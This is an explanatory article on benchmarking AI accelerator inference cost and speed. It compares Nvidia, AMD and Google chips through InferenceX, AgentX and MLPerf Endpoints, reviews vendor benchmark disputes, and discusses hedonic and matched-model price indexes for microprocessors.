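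The InferenceX tests first ran every night. According to SemiAnalysis's *About InferenceX*, they now run whenever the software or settings change, and cover more than 20 models. The chips tested include Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and OpenAI's Jalapeño. Costs come from SemiAnalysis's estimates of hyperscalers' total cost of ownership or from rental prices. Anyone can read the log behind each result, but chip vendors supply hardware and help with the tuning.

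The ranking of the GB200 and B200 depends on response speed. At 60 tokens per second per user, the GB200 produces nearly three times as many tokens per GPU as the B200, and up to 2.8 times as many per dollar at the July TCO estimates. At 130 tokens per second per user, the two produce almost the same number of tokens per GPU, and the GB200 produces about 7% fewer tokens per dollar.

At 60 tokens per second, the rack's fast links help because they let more GPUs share one copy of the model. When 32 GPUs share DeepSeek R1, each has to read about 21 billion parameters, compared with about 84 billion when eight share it. By 130 tokens per second, the work fits within eight GPUs, and sharing the model among more of them no longer helps.

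At still higher speeds, the GB200 can be much worse value than the B200. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, with data from August 2026, running the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user cost $5.92 per million tokens on the GB200, 2.75 times as much as on the B200. AMD's MI355X could not reach that speed.

Gains over the older Hopper generation vary even more. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell systems produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens per second per user. At 75 tokens per second per user, a GB200 had up to 55 times the throughput of an H100, or about 35 times the throughput per dollar of total cost of ownership at the July estimates. Part of the gain comes from comparing Blackwell in FP4 with the H100 in FP8. When both used FP8, the largest gain per GPU fell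 from 100 times to 65 times.

The lowest of these figures is probably the most representative, because Patel and colleagues found that mid-range providers of DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens per second per user. Even a 9.7-fold gain is about three times what one would expect from the specification sheets, since moving from an H100 in FP8 to a GB200 in FP4 multiplies peak speed per TCO dollar by only 3.1. Faster links, more memory and better software explain much of the difference.

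### Long agent sessions

The original InferenceX tests use random text and a single question and answer, so they poorly represent the workload of a coding agent. An agent calls the model repeatedly and sends the session's growing history each time. To test this workload, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed 393 sessions that colleagues had recorded while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,000 prompt tokens and 444 answer tokens.

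For privacy, AgentX replaces the original text with synthetic text but preserves the length of each request, the pauses while the agent used a tool, and the pattern of repeated passages. The tester sets the number of sessions running at once, lets the cache fill, and then measures for an hour.

Memory matters much more in this test because the chip can reuse a session's history only if the cache is still available. An eight-GPU B300 server running 384 sessions had 91% of its prompt tokens cached in GPU memory, compared with 73% for a B200 server running 196 sessions. The B300 has 50% more memory but had room for about twice as many cached tokens, presumably because the model's weights take up the same amount of space on both. The B300's higher cost offset most of this advantage, and the two chips performed about equally per TCO dollar.

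The results differ widely among models and speeds:

- On Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user, Nvidia hardware performed more than 20 times as well as AMD's using the same serving software.
- On GLM 5.3 at 150, Nvidia's advantage was up to fivefold in cost.
- On Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X with AMD's own software beat the GB300 on performance per dollar when a whole request took 40 to 60 seconds.
- On MiniMax M3, the eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers beat Nvidia's 72-GPU racks per TCO dollar.

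Quilici and colleagues attribute the last result largely to software. The program that assigned requests to GPUs became a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the code that spreads this model across a whole rack. The rack's ranking could therefore improve without hardware changes.

Interactivity alone can give a misleading picture of agent work because it excludes the wait for the first token. Consider a 444-token answer that arrives at 100 tokens per second. If the first token takes half a second, the user receives about 90 tokens per second over the whole request. If it takes five seconds, the user receives 47. SemiAnalysis calls this figure end-to-end normalized interactivity:

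end-to-end normalized interactivity = answer tokens ÷ total time for the request

Operators can easily raise throughput by accepting slower responses, or the reverse. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised output throughput by 141% but increased the median time to first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. They say that most live services aim to deliver the first token within five seconds in 90% of cases, so neither version would suit a user waiting at a screen. The change might still suit a job that runs overnight.

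Another approach is to set a required speed and count how many users a system can serve at that speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) does this with recorded coding sessions and ranks systems by agents per megawatt. To measure price-performance, an analyst would divide the number of agents by the system's hourly cost instead of its power use.

### MLPerf Endpoints and measured steps

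MLPerf Endpoints is a newer benchmark from MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf Training. In older MLPerf inference tests, the program that sent requests ran together with the model it was testing. In Endpoints, the program sends requests to a web address, so the same test works on a company's own servers and on a cloud service. MLCommons released a demonstration version in March 2026 with results from AMD, Google, Intel, KRAI and Nvidia. Companies can submit results at any time instead of waiting for a submission round, although peer review still applies.

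Each submission reports results at several numbers of simultaneous requests. MLCommons plots these results as steps rather than a smooth line, which can show performance that nobody has achieved. Suppose a system that costs $3 an hour produces 1,000 tokens per second in total when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 400 when each user gets 60. If the required speed is 50 tokens per second per user, a straight line between the two measurements gives a total of 700 tokens per second, or $1.19 per million tokens. The step gives 400, or $2.08 per million, because only the measurement at 60 meets the requirement.

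Patel and colleagues interpolated between InferenceX results when they compared chips at an exact speed. They considered the estimates reasonable, and such estimates probably are when there are many measured points. A step function is safer for a buyer who needs a guaranteed minimum speed. But it can make a system look worse than it is if the submitter has no result near the relevant speed, which can distort a ratio between two chips.

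Headline throughput from Endpoints also needs to be reported with response speed. In July's v0.7 results, CoreWeave reported 441,740 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 with 16,384 simultaneous requests. That is only about 27 tokens per second for each request, and the 95th-percentile wait for the first token was 5.8 seconds.

Version 1.0 followed in November and included Rubin. Koparkar compares it with the GB300 on Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user, measured over the whole request. The last row of the table uses SemiAnalysis's July TCO estimates:

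| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Throughput per GPU | 1,294 | 46 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.77 | $13.93 |

Nvidia advertises the result as more than ten times the throughput per watt. The gain is 28 times per GPU and 18 times per dollar of total cost of ownership. Rubin's largest per-GPU gain over the GB300 on MLPerf Training was 1.94 times.

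The 18-fold gain is a poor estimate of Rubin's general advantage. The GB300 was handling only one request per GPU, which suggests it was near the top of its speed range. It might serve many more users at 45 tokens per second, but a comparison that requires at least 50 excludes that result. Rubin's 90th-percentile wait for the first token was also twice as long. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not Rubin's.

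Nvidia reports an even larger gain on AgentX, with up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia ran this test itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. In SemiAnalysis's August data, the GB300 could not reach 200 tokens per second per user on the same workload, so 160 may also have been close to its limit.

Ibarra and colleagues found a smaller gain in July. Their early Rubin samples delivered five times the performance per dollar of the GB200 on DeepSeek R1. This is still well above the 1.8-fold gain in dense FP4 or FP8 peak performance per TCO dollar. The older chip in this comparison was the GB200, not the GB300.

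### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Matching the response speed is only the start. A fair comparison between chips also needs the same conditions in several other respects:

- The model. In SemiAnalysis's AgentX data for autumn 2026, a million tokens on the B300 cost 3.0 cents with GLM and 0.7 cents with Qwen3.5, both at 100 tokens per second per user.
- The number format. In early tests by Patel and colleagues, the GB300's gains over the GB200 were up to 1.5 times in FP8 but only 1.1 times in FP4, the opposite of what their peak speeds suggest.
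- Accuracy. Faster settings can damage the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that 24 of 103 online services for open models scored significantly below a reference copy of the same model.
- Prompt and answer length. Long prompts mostly test arithmetic speed, while long answers mostly test memory bandwidth.
- Caching. The random text in the original InferenceX tests rules out reuse between requests. In AgentX, a fix to AMD's software raised the share of prompt tokens it could reuse from 5.6% to 96%.
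- Speculative decoding (guessing several tokens ahead). Turning it on cut the GB300's cost on DeepSeek R1 from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at 150 tokens per second per user.
- The tokens in the denominator. With 8,192 prompt tokens and 1,024 answer tokens, a cost of $0.10 per million tokens of both kinds is the same as $0.90 per million answer tokens.

Measured cost also depends on the workload and on which tokens are counted. On a B200 running Qwen3.5 at 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost 4.4 cents in the fixed-length test and 0.7 cents in AgentX. The hardware, model and speed were the same, but most AgentX tokens were prompt tokens that the chip had already processed. If the whole cost of a typical AgentX request were divided by its answer tokens alone, 3 cents per million tokens would become nearly $10 per million answer tokens.

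The gain from speculative decoding depends on how many guesses are right, and synthetic text can make guessing unusually easy or hard. AgentX therefore fixes the average number of correct guesses for each model and method, using rates measured on realistic coding tasks. The gain also shrinks when a chip serves many users, since checking guesses uses spare arithmetic capacity that a busy chip doesn't have. If only one chip in a comparison uses speculative decoding, readers can easily mistake a software gain for a hardware gain.

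Accuracy checks can reveal serious errors that speed tests miss. Quilici and colleagues describe a caching bug that put stored data in the wrong places. When tested on finding 128 facts in long prompts, a model found two with the bug and all 128 after the fix. A benchmark that only counted tokens would have rated the faulty system as fast and cheap.

The date of the software affects inference results as much as it affects training results. In SemiAnalysis's fixed-length test of Qwen3.5, the GB200's cost at 100 tokens per second per user fell by 81% within two months of 18 September, while the B200's fell by 38%. The GB200 was then 1.6 times as expensive as the B200, which implies that it had been about five times as expensive before the declines. An analyst measuring hardware progress should use current software on both chips and report the gain at several speeds that the older chip can comfortably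 reach.

### Why falling API prices do not measure hardware progress

An API price is what a company charges developers to use its model, usually per million tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest available API prices from April 2024 to October 2025 to estimate the cost of running language models on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, far faster than any estimate of improvement in hardware price-performance.

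Most of the fall came from developers getting the same score with smaller models or less computation, and from competition reducing margins. To estimate the first effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which should carry smaller markups because any company can run them. They then divided out the hardware trend of 30% a year from Rahman's study. This left a gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

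This calculation assumes a rate of hardware progress, so it cannot independently estimate that rate. If hardware price-performance grew by 49% a year instead of 30%, the estimate for algorithms would fall from about 3 to 2.6. The authors also found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on one science benchmark but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Better chips should make all models cheaper to run, so they can hardly explain such a wide gap.

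Tracking the price of one unchanged model doesn't isolate hardware improvements, because that price also depends on response speed, serving software and the seller's margin. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 offered about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues argue that this required only serving fewer users per chip, not new hardware. Conversely, a company can cut its price by responding more slowly.

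Margins leave further room for price cuts. The cloud company Crusoe charged $5.40 per million output tokens for DeepSeek R1 at 36 tokens per second per user. Patel and colleagues estimated its cost at no more than $2.96, assuming H200s or better and efficient software. Crusoe could therefore have cut its price by about 45% without replacing any chips.

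## Judging benchmark comparisons published by chip vendors

Chip companies publish many of the speed comparisons that buyers see, and they choose the settings themselves. AMD and Nvidia published contradictory results for the same two chips in December 2023, but both gave enough detail for an outsider to reconcile them.

### The MI300X against the H100

When AMD launched the MI300X on 6 December 2023, it claimed that eight of the chips had up to 1.6 times the throughput of eight H100s on the language model BLOOM 176B (AMD, 2023). The test used prompts of 1,948 tokens and answers of 100 tokens. AMD chose the batch size (the number of requests processed together) that gave each server its highest throughput, and mentioned no limit on response time.

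These settings favored the MI300X, which has more memory. In a 16-bit format, BLOOM's weights take up 352 GB. That leaves 288 GB for users' caches on the H100 server and 1,184 GB on the MI300X server, so the MI300X server has room for about four times as many simultaneous requests.

The argument that followed was about a different launch result, AMD's claim that its server was 1.4 times as fast as Nvidia's at answering a single request on Llama 2 70B. The test used 2,048 prompt tokens and 128 answer tokens, and both servers ran the open-source program vLLM in FP16.

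Nvidia replied within days that AMD had not used optimised software and that the H100, "if benchmarked properly, is 2x faster". It ran the same request on eight H100s using FP8 and TensorRT-LLM, its own serving software, and got an answer in 1.7 seconds. It estimated the MI300X's speed without testing one, by running vLLM on its own H100s and multiplying the result by AMD's claimed advantage.

The "2x" is easy to misread because it appears to compare the optimised H100 with an H100 running vLLM, not with the MI300X. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fires Back At AMD* gives the H100's lead over the MI300X in Nvidia's results as 47%. If the MI300X was 1.4 times as fast as an H100 running vLLM, the optimised H100 was 1.47 × 1.4 = 2.06 times as fast as one running vLLM.

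Nvidia's chart also included results with larger batches. With a limit of 2.5 seconds per request, the H100 server completed more than five requests a second, compared with less than one when it handled them one at a time. A reader on Nvidia's forum objected to showing the H100's throughput on the same graph as AMD's latency result. The objection was fair, because the MI300X result was for a single request, which Nvidia estimated took about 2.5 seconds, while Nvidia's published commands for the H100 use a batch of 14.

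AMD (2023) answered on 15 December with new measurements:

| Result | MI300X settings | H100 settings | MI300X speed, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD at launch | vLLM, FP16 | vLLM, FP16 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia's reply | Estimated from AMD's launch claim | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | 0.7 |
| AMD, 15 December | vLLM, FP16, newer optimisations | vLLM, FP16 | 2.1 |
| AMD, 15 December | vLLM, FP16, newer optimisations | TensorRT-LLM, FP16 | 1.3 |
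| AMD, 15 December | vLLM, FP16, newer optimisations | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | About 1 |

AMD gave no number for the last comparison, describing the chips as "comparable".

The table shows the effect of each choice. AMD's software work raised the ratio by a factor of 1.5 in about a month. Switching the H100 to TensorRT-LLM lowered it by a factor of 1.6, and switching to FP8 lowered it by roughly another 1.3. Together, the two H100 changes lowered the ratio by a factor of about 2.1, close to the doubling that Nvidia had measured. The companies therefore agreed on how fast the H100 was. Nvidia's comparison used out-of-date results for the MI300X, and AMD's ratio of 2.1 used slow software on the H100. With the best software then available for each, the chips were about level.

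AMD said it used FP16 because the format was popular and vLLM did not yet support FP8. The format matters a lot for single requests because memory bandwidth limits their speed. The MI300X had 1.6 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so a lead of 1.3 times in FP16 is plausible.

Neither company included a price, and a single-request test is a poor basis for calculating one. SemiAnalysis's July 2026 figure for the H100's total cost of ownership is $1.17 an hour. At that rate, Nvidia's server would cost about $35 per million answer tokens when handling one request at a time and about $4 at five requests a second.

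### What later tests found

In August 2024, AMD entered the MI300X in MLPerf, whose results are peer-reviewed. TechSpot reports that eight chips produced 21,028 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B in the server scenario and 23,514 offline, slightly less than the H100. The MI300X's FP16 peak is 32% higher than the H100's, so it used a smaller share of its capacity. The Next Platform's *The First AI Benchmarks Pitting AMD Against Nvidia* points out that MLPerf doesn't report how fully a GPU uses its processors or memory, which makes the cause hard to identify.

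Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, spent six months testing both companies' chips. AMD's MI300X was faster and cheaper than NVIDIA's H100 on Llama 3 405B. On the smaller Llama 3 70B, the H100 was faster for chat when users needed quick responses, but the MI300X was cheaper per token because of its lower total cost of ownership. The H100 was cheaper when users could wait longer than about 20 seconds.

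Those costs apply to owners. For customers renting for less than six months, Nvidia's chips always gave more performance per dollar because few clouds offered AMD's. To match the performance per dollar of Nvidia's newer H200 for chat, AMD's MI300X had to rent for $1.90 an hour, but one-month contracts cost more than $2.50. Chen and colleagues also report that a quarter of the models tested on AMD hardware failed accuracy tests, a problem that speed results alone would not show.

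### The 2026 dispute over number formats

In March 2026, chip vendors drew opposite conclusions from the same public InferenceX data. Nvidia presented a slide on which a GB300 rack delivered 50 times as many tokens per watt as the Hopper generation, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. The slide placed the "competition" between Hopper and the GB300.

AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) argues that Nvidia's settings all favoured Nvidia. The GB300 ran DeepSeek in FP4 with short prompts and answers, and used speculative decoding to guess three tokens ahead, whereas AMD's default was one. AMD says that with FP8 and no speculative decoding on either chip, the MI355X cost less per token than the GB300 at speeds of 60 tokens per second per user and above. AMD also claims a lead in FP4 above 80 tokens per second, but only over GB300s running the open-source program SGLang,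 and not over the GB300 results with TensorRT-LLM in the same chart.

Nvidia argues that customers buy the chips, the rack and the software together. It attributes its gains to designing all three jointly, and describes the 50-fold figure as an upper limit for work that needs fast responses. Switching off FP4 and speculative decoding makes the settings equal, but also removes features that a customer would use.

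A test from the month before supports parts of both arguments. Patel and colleagues found that, with SGLang in FP8 on a single server, AMD's chips did more work per dollar of total cost of ownership than Nvidia's. But the largest AI services use FP4, read prompts and generate answers on separate chips, and spread a model over many GPUs. AMD's software handled each of these techniques reasonably well alone but was not competitive when combining them. Nvidia's comparison was therefore more relevant to a large service whose models worked well in FP4, while a company that needed FP8 and ran single servers had good reason to prefer AMD's.

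### Nvidia's claim of one-tenth the cost

NVIDIA says Rubin delivers inference at "one-tenth the cost per million tokens" of Blackwell. The company's notes limit the claim to one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. The comparison is with the GB200 in "highly interactive" use.

Nvidia doesn't state the exact speed at which it calculated the tenfold difference, but one of its datasheets gives a better idea. The datasheet's chart covers latencies from 20 to 40 seconds and costs up to $10 per million tokens. If latency means the time for a whole request, an 8,000-token answer arrives at an average of 200 to 400 tokens per second. Typical providers of DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens per second.

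Nvidia doesn't give the hourly costs either. Rubin costs more per hour than the GB200, so throughput must rise more than tenfold for the cost per token to fall tenfold. The required gain is about 19-fold using SemiAnalysis's TCO estimates and 23-fold using Morgan Stanley's price for a Rubin rack. Nvidia's notes also omit the number format, the software versions and any use of speculative decoding. Nvidia labels a separate training claim as "projected" but describes the inference figures only as "subject to change", so a reader can't tell whether it measured them.

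Much of the gain may come from using the GB200 as the baseline. In SemiAnalysis's August data for another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB200 cost 2.75 times as much per token as the B200 at 200 tokens per second per user. If the same ratio held for Kimi-K2-Thinking, Rubin's tenfold advantage over the GB200 would be only 3.6-fold over the B200, which is also a Blackwell chip.

Evidence from other tests covers different models and speeds:

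- The fivefold gain in performance per dollar that Ibarra and colleagues calculated for DeepSeek R1 relies on Rubin measurements from CoreWeave, which SemiAnalysis had not verified.
- CoreWeave reports ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. It rents out Rubin hardware, and its figure measures power use, not cost.
- MLPerf results listed by NVIDIA show 72 Rubin GPUs producing 1.18 million tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1, and 288 GB300s producing 2.71 million. That is 1.75 times as much per GPU, or only 1.1 times as much per TCO dollar.

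The MLPerf gain is probably so small because the test allows much slower responses. At the other extreme, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that Rubin's cost per token is up to 35 times lower than the GB300's, based on the company's own unreviewed AgentX run.

Such a claim can still turn out to be true. In 2024, Jensen Huang said that Blackwell would be up to 30 times as fast as the H100 at inference, and Patel and colleagues later measured a 55-fold gain. But at more ordinary speeds, Blackwell's advantage per dollar was less than tenfold. Nvidia's tenfold claim for Rubin may also be accurate at speeds the GB200 can barely reach, but an ordinary chat service should expect a much smaller saving.

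### Reports that vendors pay for

The analyst firm Signal65 has published comparisons that favour each company. Lewis, Fellows and Moccari (2026), in *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform*, a report commissioned by AMD, found that the MI355X produced up to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200. Its published ratios imply that the B200 cost 1.66 times as much per hour to rent. On SemiAnalysis's TCO estimates, the B200 costs only 1.15 times as much to own, which changes the results considerably:

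| Model | MI355X throughput, B200 = 1 | Tokens per rental dollar, as published | Tokens per TCO dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.27 | 2.11 | 1.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.85 | 1.42 | 0.99 |

Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* used InferenceMAX data from December 2025 to compare the GB200 and MI355X on DeepSeek R1. At 75 tokens per second per user, the fastest rate the MI355X could reach, it put the GB200's cost per token at one-fifteenth of the MI355X's. That figure combines a 28-fold difference in throughput with Oracle's list prices of $16.00 an hour for the GB200 and $8.60 for the MI355X. At 25 tokens per second per user, the GB200 had 5.9 times the throughput and about one-third the cost per token.

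The firm's two reports also give different results for the B200. In the December data, the B200 was nearly three times as fast as the MI355X on GPT-OSS 120B at 100 tokens per second per user. In the report for AMD seven months later, the MI355X had 1.3 times the B200's throughput. Newer software may explain part of the reversal, and the later figure isn't for a fixed response speed. A sponsor has an interest in which models, rival chips and prices a report covers, though its payment doesn't make the measurements wrong. The report for AMD compared the MI355X with the B200 but left out the GB200, which had beaten the MI355X by much more than the B200 had.

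### When vendors' engineers tune an independent test

InferenceX is more open than most commissioned reports because SemiAnalysis publishes the benchmark's code, but it still depends on machines and engineers from the companies whose chips it tests.

The case for this help is that outsiders can't find the best settings by themselves. Chen and colleagues say they had to rely on configurations from both vendors because the serving programs had so many poorly documented options. One round of tests on one type of GPU took 60 to 120 hours, while the software changed almost weekly. Without expert help, a benchmark partly measures the tester's skill, and the H100's twofold gain in December 2023 shows how large that effect can be. Large customers also get help from vendors' engineers, so tuned results may be close to what those customers achieve.

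The objection to tuned results is that a company with more engineers and test machines gets better results from equally good hardware. Patel and colleagues heard that AMD would work on combining FP4 with multi-server inference only after Chinese New Year, because most of the engineers involved were in China. Tuned results can also mislead smaller buyers. Chen and colleagues expect most users to fall short of peak performance because they can't test every combination of settings.

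On balance, vendor tuning makes the test a fairer measure of what the hardware can do, provided that both companies can take part and the settings are public. The results are a less useful guide for a buyer without specialist engineers. Also testing each chip with its default settings would show how much of the result depends on that expertise.

Vendors also prefer different benchmarks. Nvidia's *What third-party benchmark sources should enterprise buyers use* (2026) recommends InferenceX and quotes Nvidia's own results from it. AMD (2026) prefers MLPerf Endpoints, which a consortium governs, to tests "controlled by a single organization", although it had used InferenceX data against Nvidia the day before. Vendors can still be selective about which results they publicise from a consortium's benchmark. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia,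 AMD and Intel each emphasised different systems, models and scenarios from the same MLPerf round.

### A checklist for vendor claims

| Detail to find | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Baseline chip and its age | Repeat the comparison with the best alternative on sale now, including other versions of the same generation |
| Software versions on both sides | Use results from the same month, with the fastest software available for each chip |
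| Number format | Compare the chips in the same format first, then in the shortest format that the model tolerates on each |
| Accuracy | Look for a test score obtained with the same settings as the speed result, and treat the speed as provisional if there is none |
| Latency | Find the tokens per second per user and the wait for the first token, then check the ratio at a speed the older chip handles comfortably |
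| Price source | Replace the vendor's hourly costs with quotes or TCO estimates made the same way for both chips |
| Measured or projected | Check that someone ran both chips, and treat a projection as a target |
| Who paid and who tuned | Find out who chose the models, rival chip and prices, and rerun the published settings before a large purchase |

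## Price indexes and official statistics for chips

A price index should record only changes in price. When a new chip differs from the old one in both price and quality, statisticians have to estimate how much of the price difference reflects a better product. Buyers comparing two generations of chips face the same problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the main US index of what producers charge, the producer price index (PPI), every month. According to the PPI, microprocessors (the general-purpose chips that run computers) almost stopped getting cheaper after 2009. Economists have disputed that result, and their arguments also apply to AI chips.

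### Matched-model indexes

A matched-model index averages the price changes of products available in both of the periods being compared and leaves out the rest. It needs no quality adjustment because each comparison is between identical products.

Suppose chip A costs $30,000 and delivers one unit of performance. Chip B then launches at $40,000 with 2.5 units, and neither chip's price changes. The index compares each chip's price only with that same chip's earlier price, so it shows no change. But a unit of performance now costs $16,000 with chip B, 47% less than the $30,000 it costs with chip A.

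The method works much better when sellers cut the prices of old chips to compete with new ones. If A's price had dropped to $16,000 when B arrived, the index would have recorded the full 47%. Price cuts on older AI chips have been too small for this to happen. According to Epoch AI, the H100's price fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025, while the GB200's arrival roughly halved the price of an H100's worth of peak performance.

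Intel's pricing changed in a way that causes this failure. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, collected the company's list prices for desktop chips. Intel cut the price of every model introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20% of models introduced from 2010 to 2012.

Introducing new models at old prices became the normal way to cut chip prices. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of Intel's i5-6400, which cost $182 and was replaced by the faster i5-7400 at the same price. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2017, Intel withdrew 13 models, introduced 12 and left the prices of the other 79 unchanged. A strict matched-model index would therefore show no price change between those quarters.

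### Hedonic indexes

A hedonic index uses regression to separate changes in quality from changes in price. The simplest version has one measure of performance and two periods:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the later period, 0 in the earlier one) + error

The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip. The coefficient d measures how much prices differ between the periods for chips of equal performance, so the price change is eᵈ − 1.

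Chips A and B alone are not enough to estimate both coefficients. Suppose a smaller chip with half a unit of performance also sold for $15,000 in the first year. First-year prices are then proportional to performance, so b is 1, and a chip with 2.5 units would have cost $75,000 that year. B costs $40,000, so the index falls by 47%.

If the two older chips remain on the price list in the second year at their old prices, and the statistician includes them, the same regression gives a fall of only 6%. If hardly anyone still buys the old chips, 47% is much closer to the truth. Sales figures for each model would show whether this is the case, but chip companies rarely publish them, so most studies give every model equal weight.

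The index also depends on b, the exponent that relates price to performance. If buyers paid in proportion to the square root of performance (b = 0.5), B would have cost about $47,400 at first-year prices, and the index would fall by 16%. A hedonic index matches the change in price per unit of performance only when b is 1.

A time-dummy index comes from a regression with an on-off variable for each period. A single regression over many years holds the coefficient on performance, b, constant, although buyers may come to value performance differently. The adjacent-period version runs a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiplies the resulting price ratios together, so falls of 40% and then 30% leave the index at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of its starting level. This lets b change, but each regression uses data on fewer chips.

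### The dispute over microprocessor prices

Byrne and colleagues ran adjacent-year regressions on Intel's desktop chips. They measured performance with scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that times chips on standard tasks, and used only the prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale. For comparison, they also used all the available prices, and replaced the SPEC score with technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and memory cache. The table shows the average yearly price change by each method:

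| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI for microprocessors | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| SPEC score, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical characteristics, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Technical characteristics, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |

All five methods give similar results for the period when Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips, but their results diverge afterwards. Over the four years to 2013, the PPI's rate implies a total price fall of 22%, compared with 89% for the preferred hedonic index.

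Byrne and colleagues suggest that list prices may have stopped falling because Intel really kept old chips expensive, in which case few people would have bought them. Alternatively, Intel may have given large customers growing discounts that didn't appear on the list. One report put its rebates to the computer maker Dell at $4.3 billion for 2003 to 2007. In either case, old list prices are a poor guide to what buyers paid, which is the argument for using only prices near launch. Discounts at launch would not distort the trend if they stayed about the same over time and across models.

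The case against using technical characteristics rests on clock speed, which stopped rising after 2004 because chips were getting too hot. Intel improved performance in other ways, mainly by adding cores and redesigning them. A regression that relies heavily on clock speed misses much of this improvement.

The hedonic index's 42% annual fall is still faster than the fall in price per unit of performance. New chips' scores on SPEC's test of several tasks at once rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, and average launch prices fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year. The index falls faster partly because its estimate of b was about 2.6 in most years after 2007, meaning that a chip with a 10% higher score cost 28% more. If a new chip were 10% faster at the same price, the index would fall by 22%, although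 the price per unit of performance would fall by only 9%.

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same kind of Intel price lists. The study used all the listed prices, month by month, and controlled for about a dozen characteristics, including clock speed, cores, cache, memory bandwidth and power. It found that prices fell by about 50% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, by 35% a year from 2006 to 2009, and by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. The PPI fell slightly faster in that last period, by 4.2% a year.

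Flamm argues that a performance score alone leaves out factors that affect a chip's price through its production cost. In a simulated market where the price of equivalent chips fell by $10, a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of about $75. Using launch prices is also open to criticism, because the first year may give too much weight to chips that few people were buying yet. Intel's economic expert said in an antitrust case that production of a new chip typically starts at low volumes for three to five quarters.

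Production costs provide a partial check on price indexes. In 2012, Intel showed investors a chart in which its cost per transistor fell by about 30% a year until 2007 and 18% a year after that. A revised chart in 2015 showed no such slowdown, but yearly declines of only 12% to 19%. By either chart, prices could have fallen 42% a year only if profit margins shrank or each transistor delivered much more performance.

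In *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors*, Sawyer and So (2018) of the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested how much the estimated fall in prices depends on the choice of variables. They repeated the preferred regression for 2009 to 2013 with their own data and got a yearly fall of 45%. Replacing the SPEC score with one that gives more credit for multiple cores reduced this to 30%, and using nine variables at once reduced it to 9%. They then tried all 512 combinations of those nine variables. The average fall was 14%, and the original combination gave the largest.

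That makes 42% look too high, but it doesn't prove that the regressions with more variables are right. Chip features often arrive together with a new generation, so a regression can attribute the effect of progress over time to a feature. In the nine-variable regression, the single-task SPEC score had a negative coefficient, which would mean that faster chips cost less, other things being equal. Such a regression may predict prices very well and still give a poor estimate of d.

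Adams and Sawyer's data allow a simpler check. Among Intel chips priced from $200 to $299, the average score on PassMark, another performance test, rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. If the average price within that range stayed about the same, performance per dollar rose by 11.5% a year, and the price of a unit of performance fell by about 10% a year. The decline in microprocessor prices probably did slow, although the PPI exaggerated the slowdown.

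### How the official method changed

The Federal Reserve, which uses its own microprocessor price index to measure industrial production, changed its method first. It used a matched-model index up to 2006 and, for later years, hedonic estimates from an early version of the study by Byrne and colleagues. Two official US indexes for the same product therefore showed very different rates of progress.

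At the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Sawyer and So looked for a rule for choosing the variables in a price regression automatically. The Bayesian information criterion scores a regression on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each extra variable. Cross-validation estimates the regression on nine-tenths of the chips, uses it to predict the prices of the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth. The two rules selected different variables in more than half of the quarters, but both gave an average price decline of about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017.

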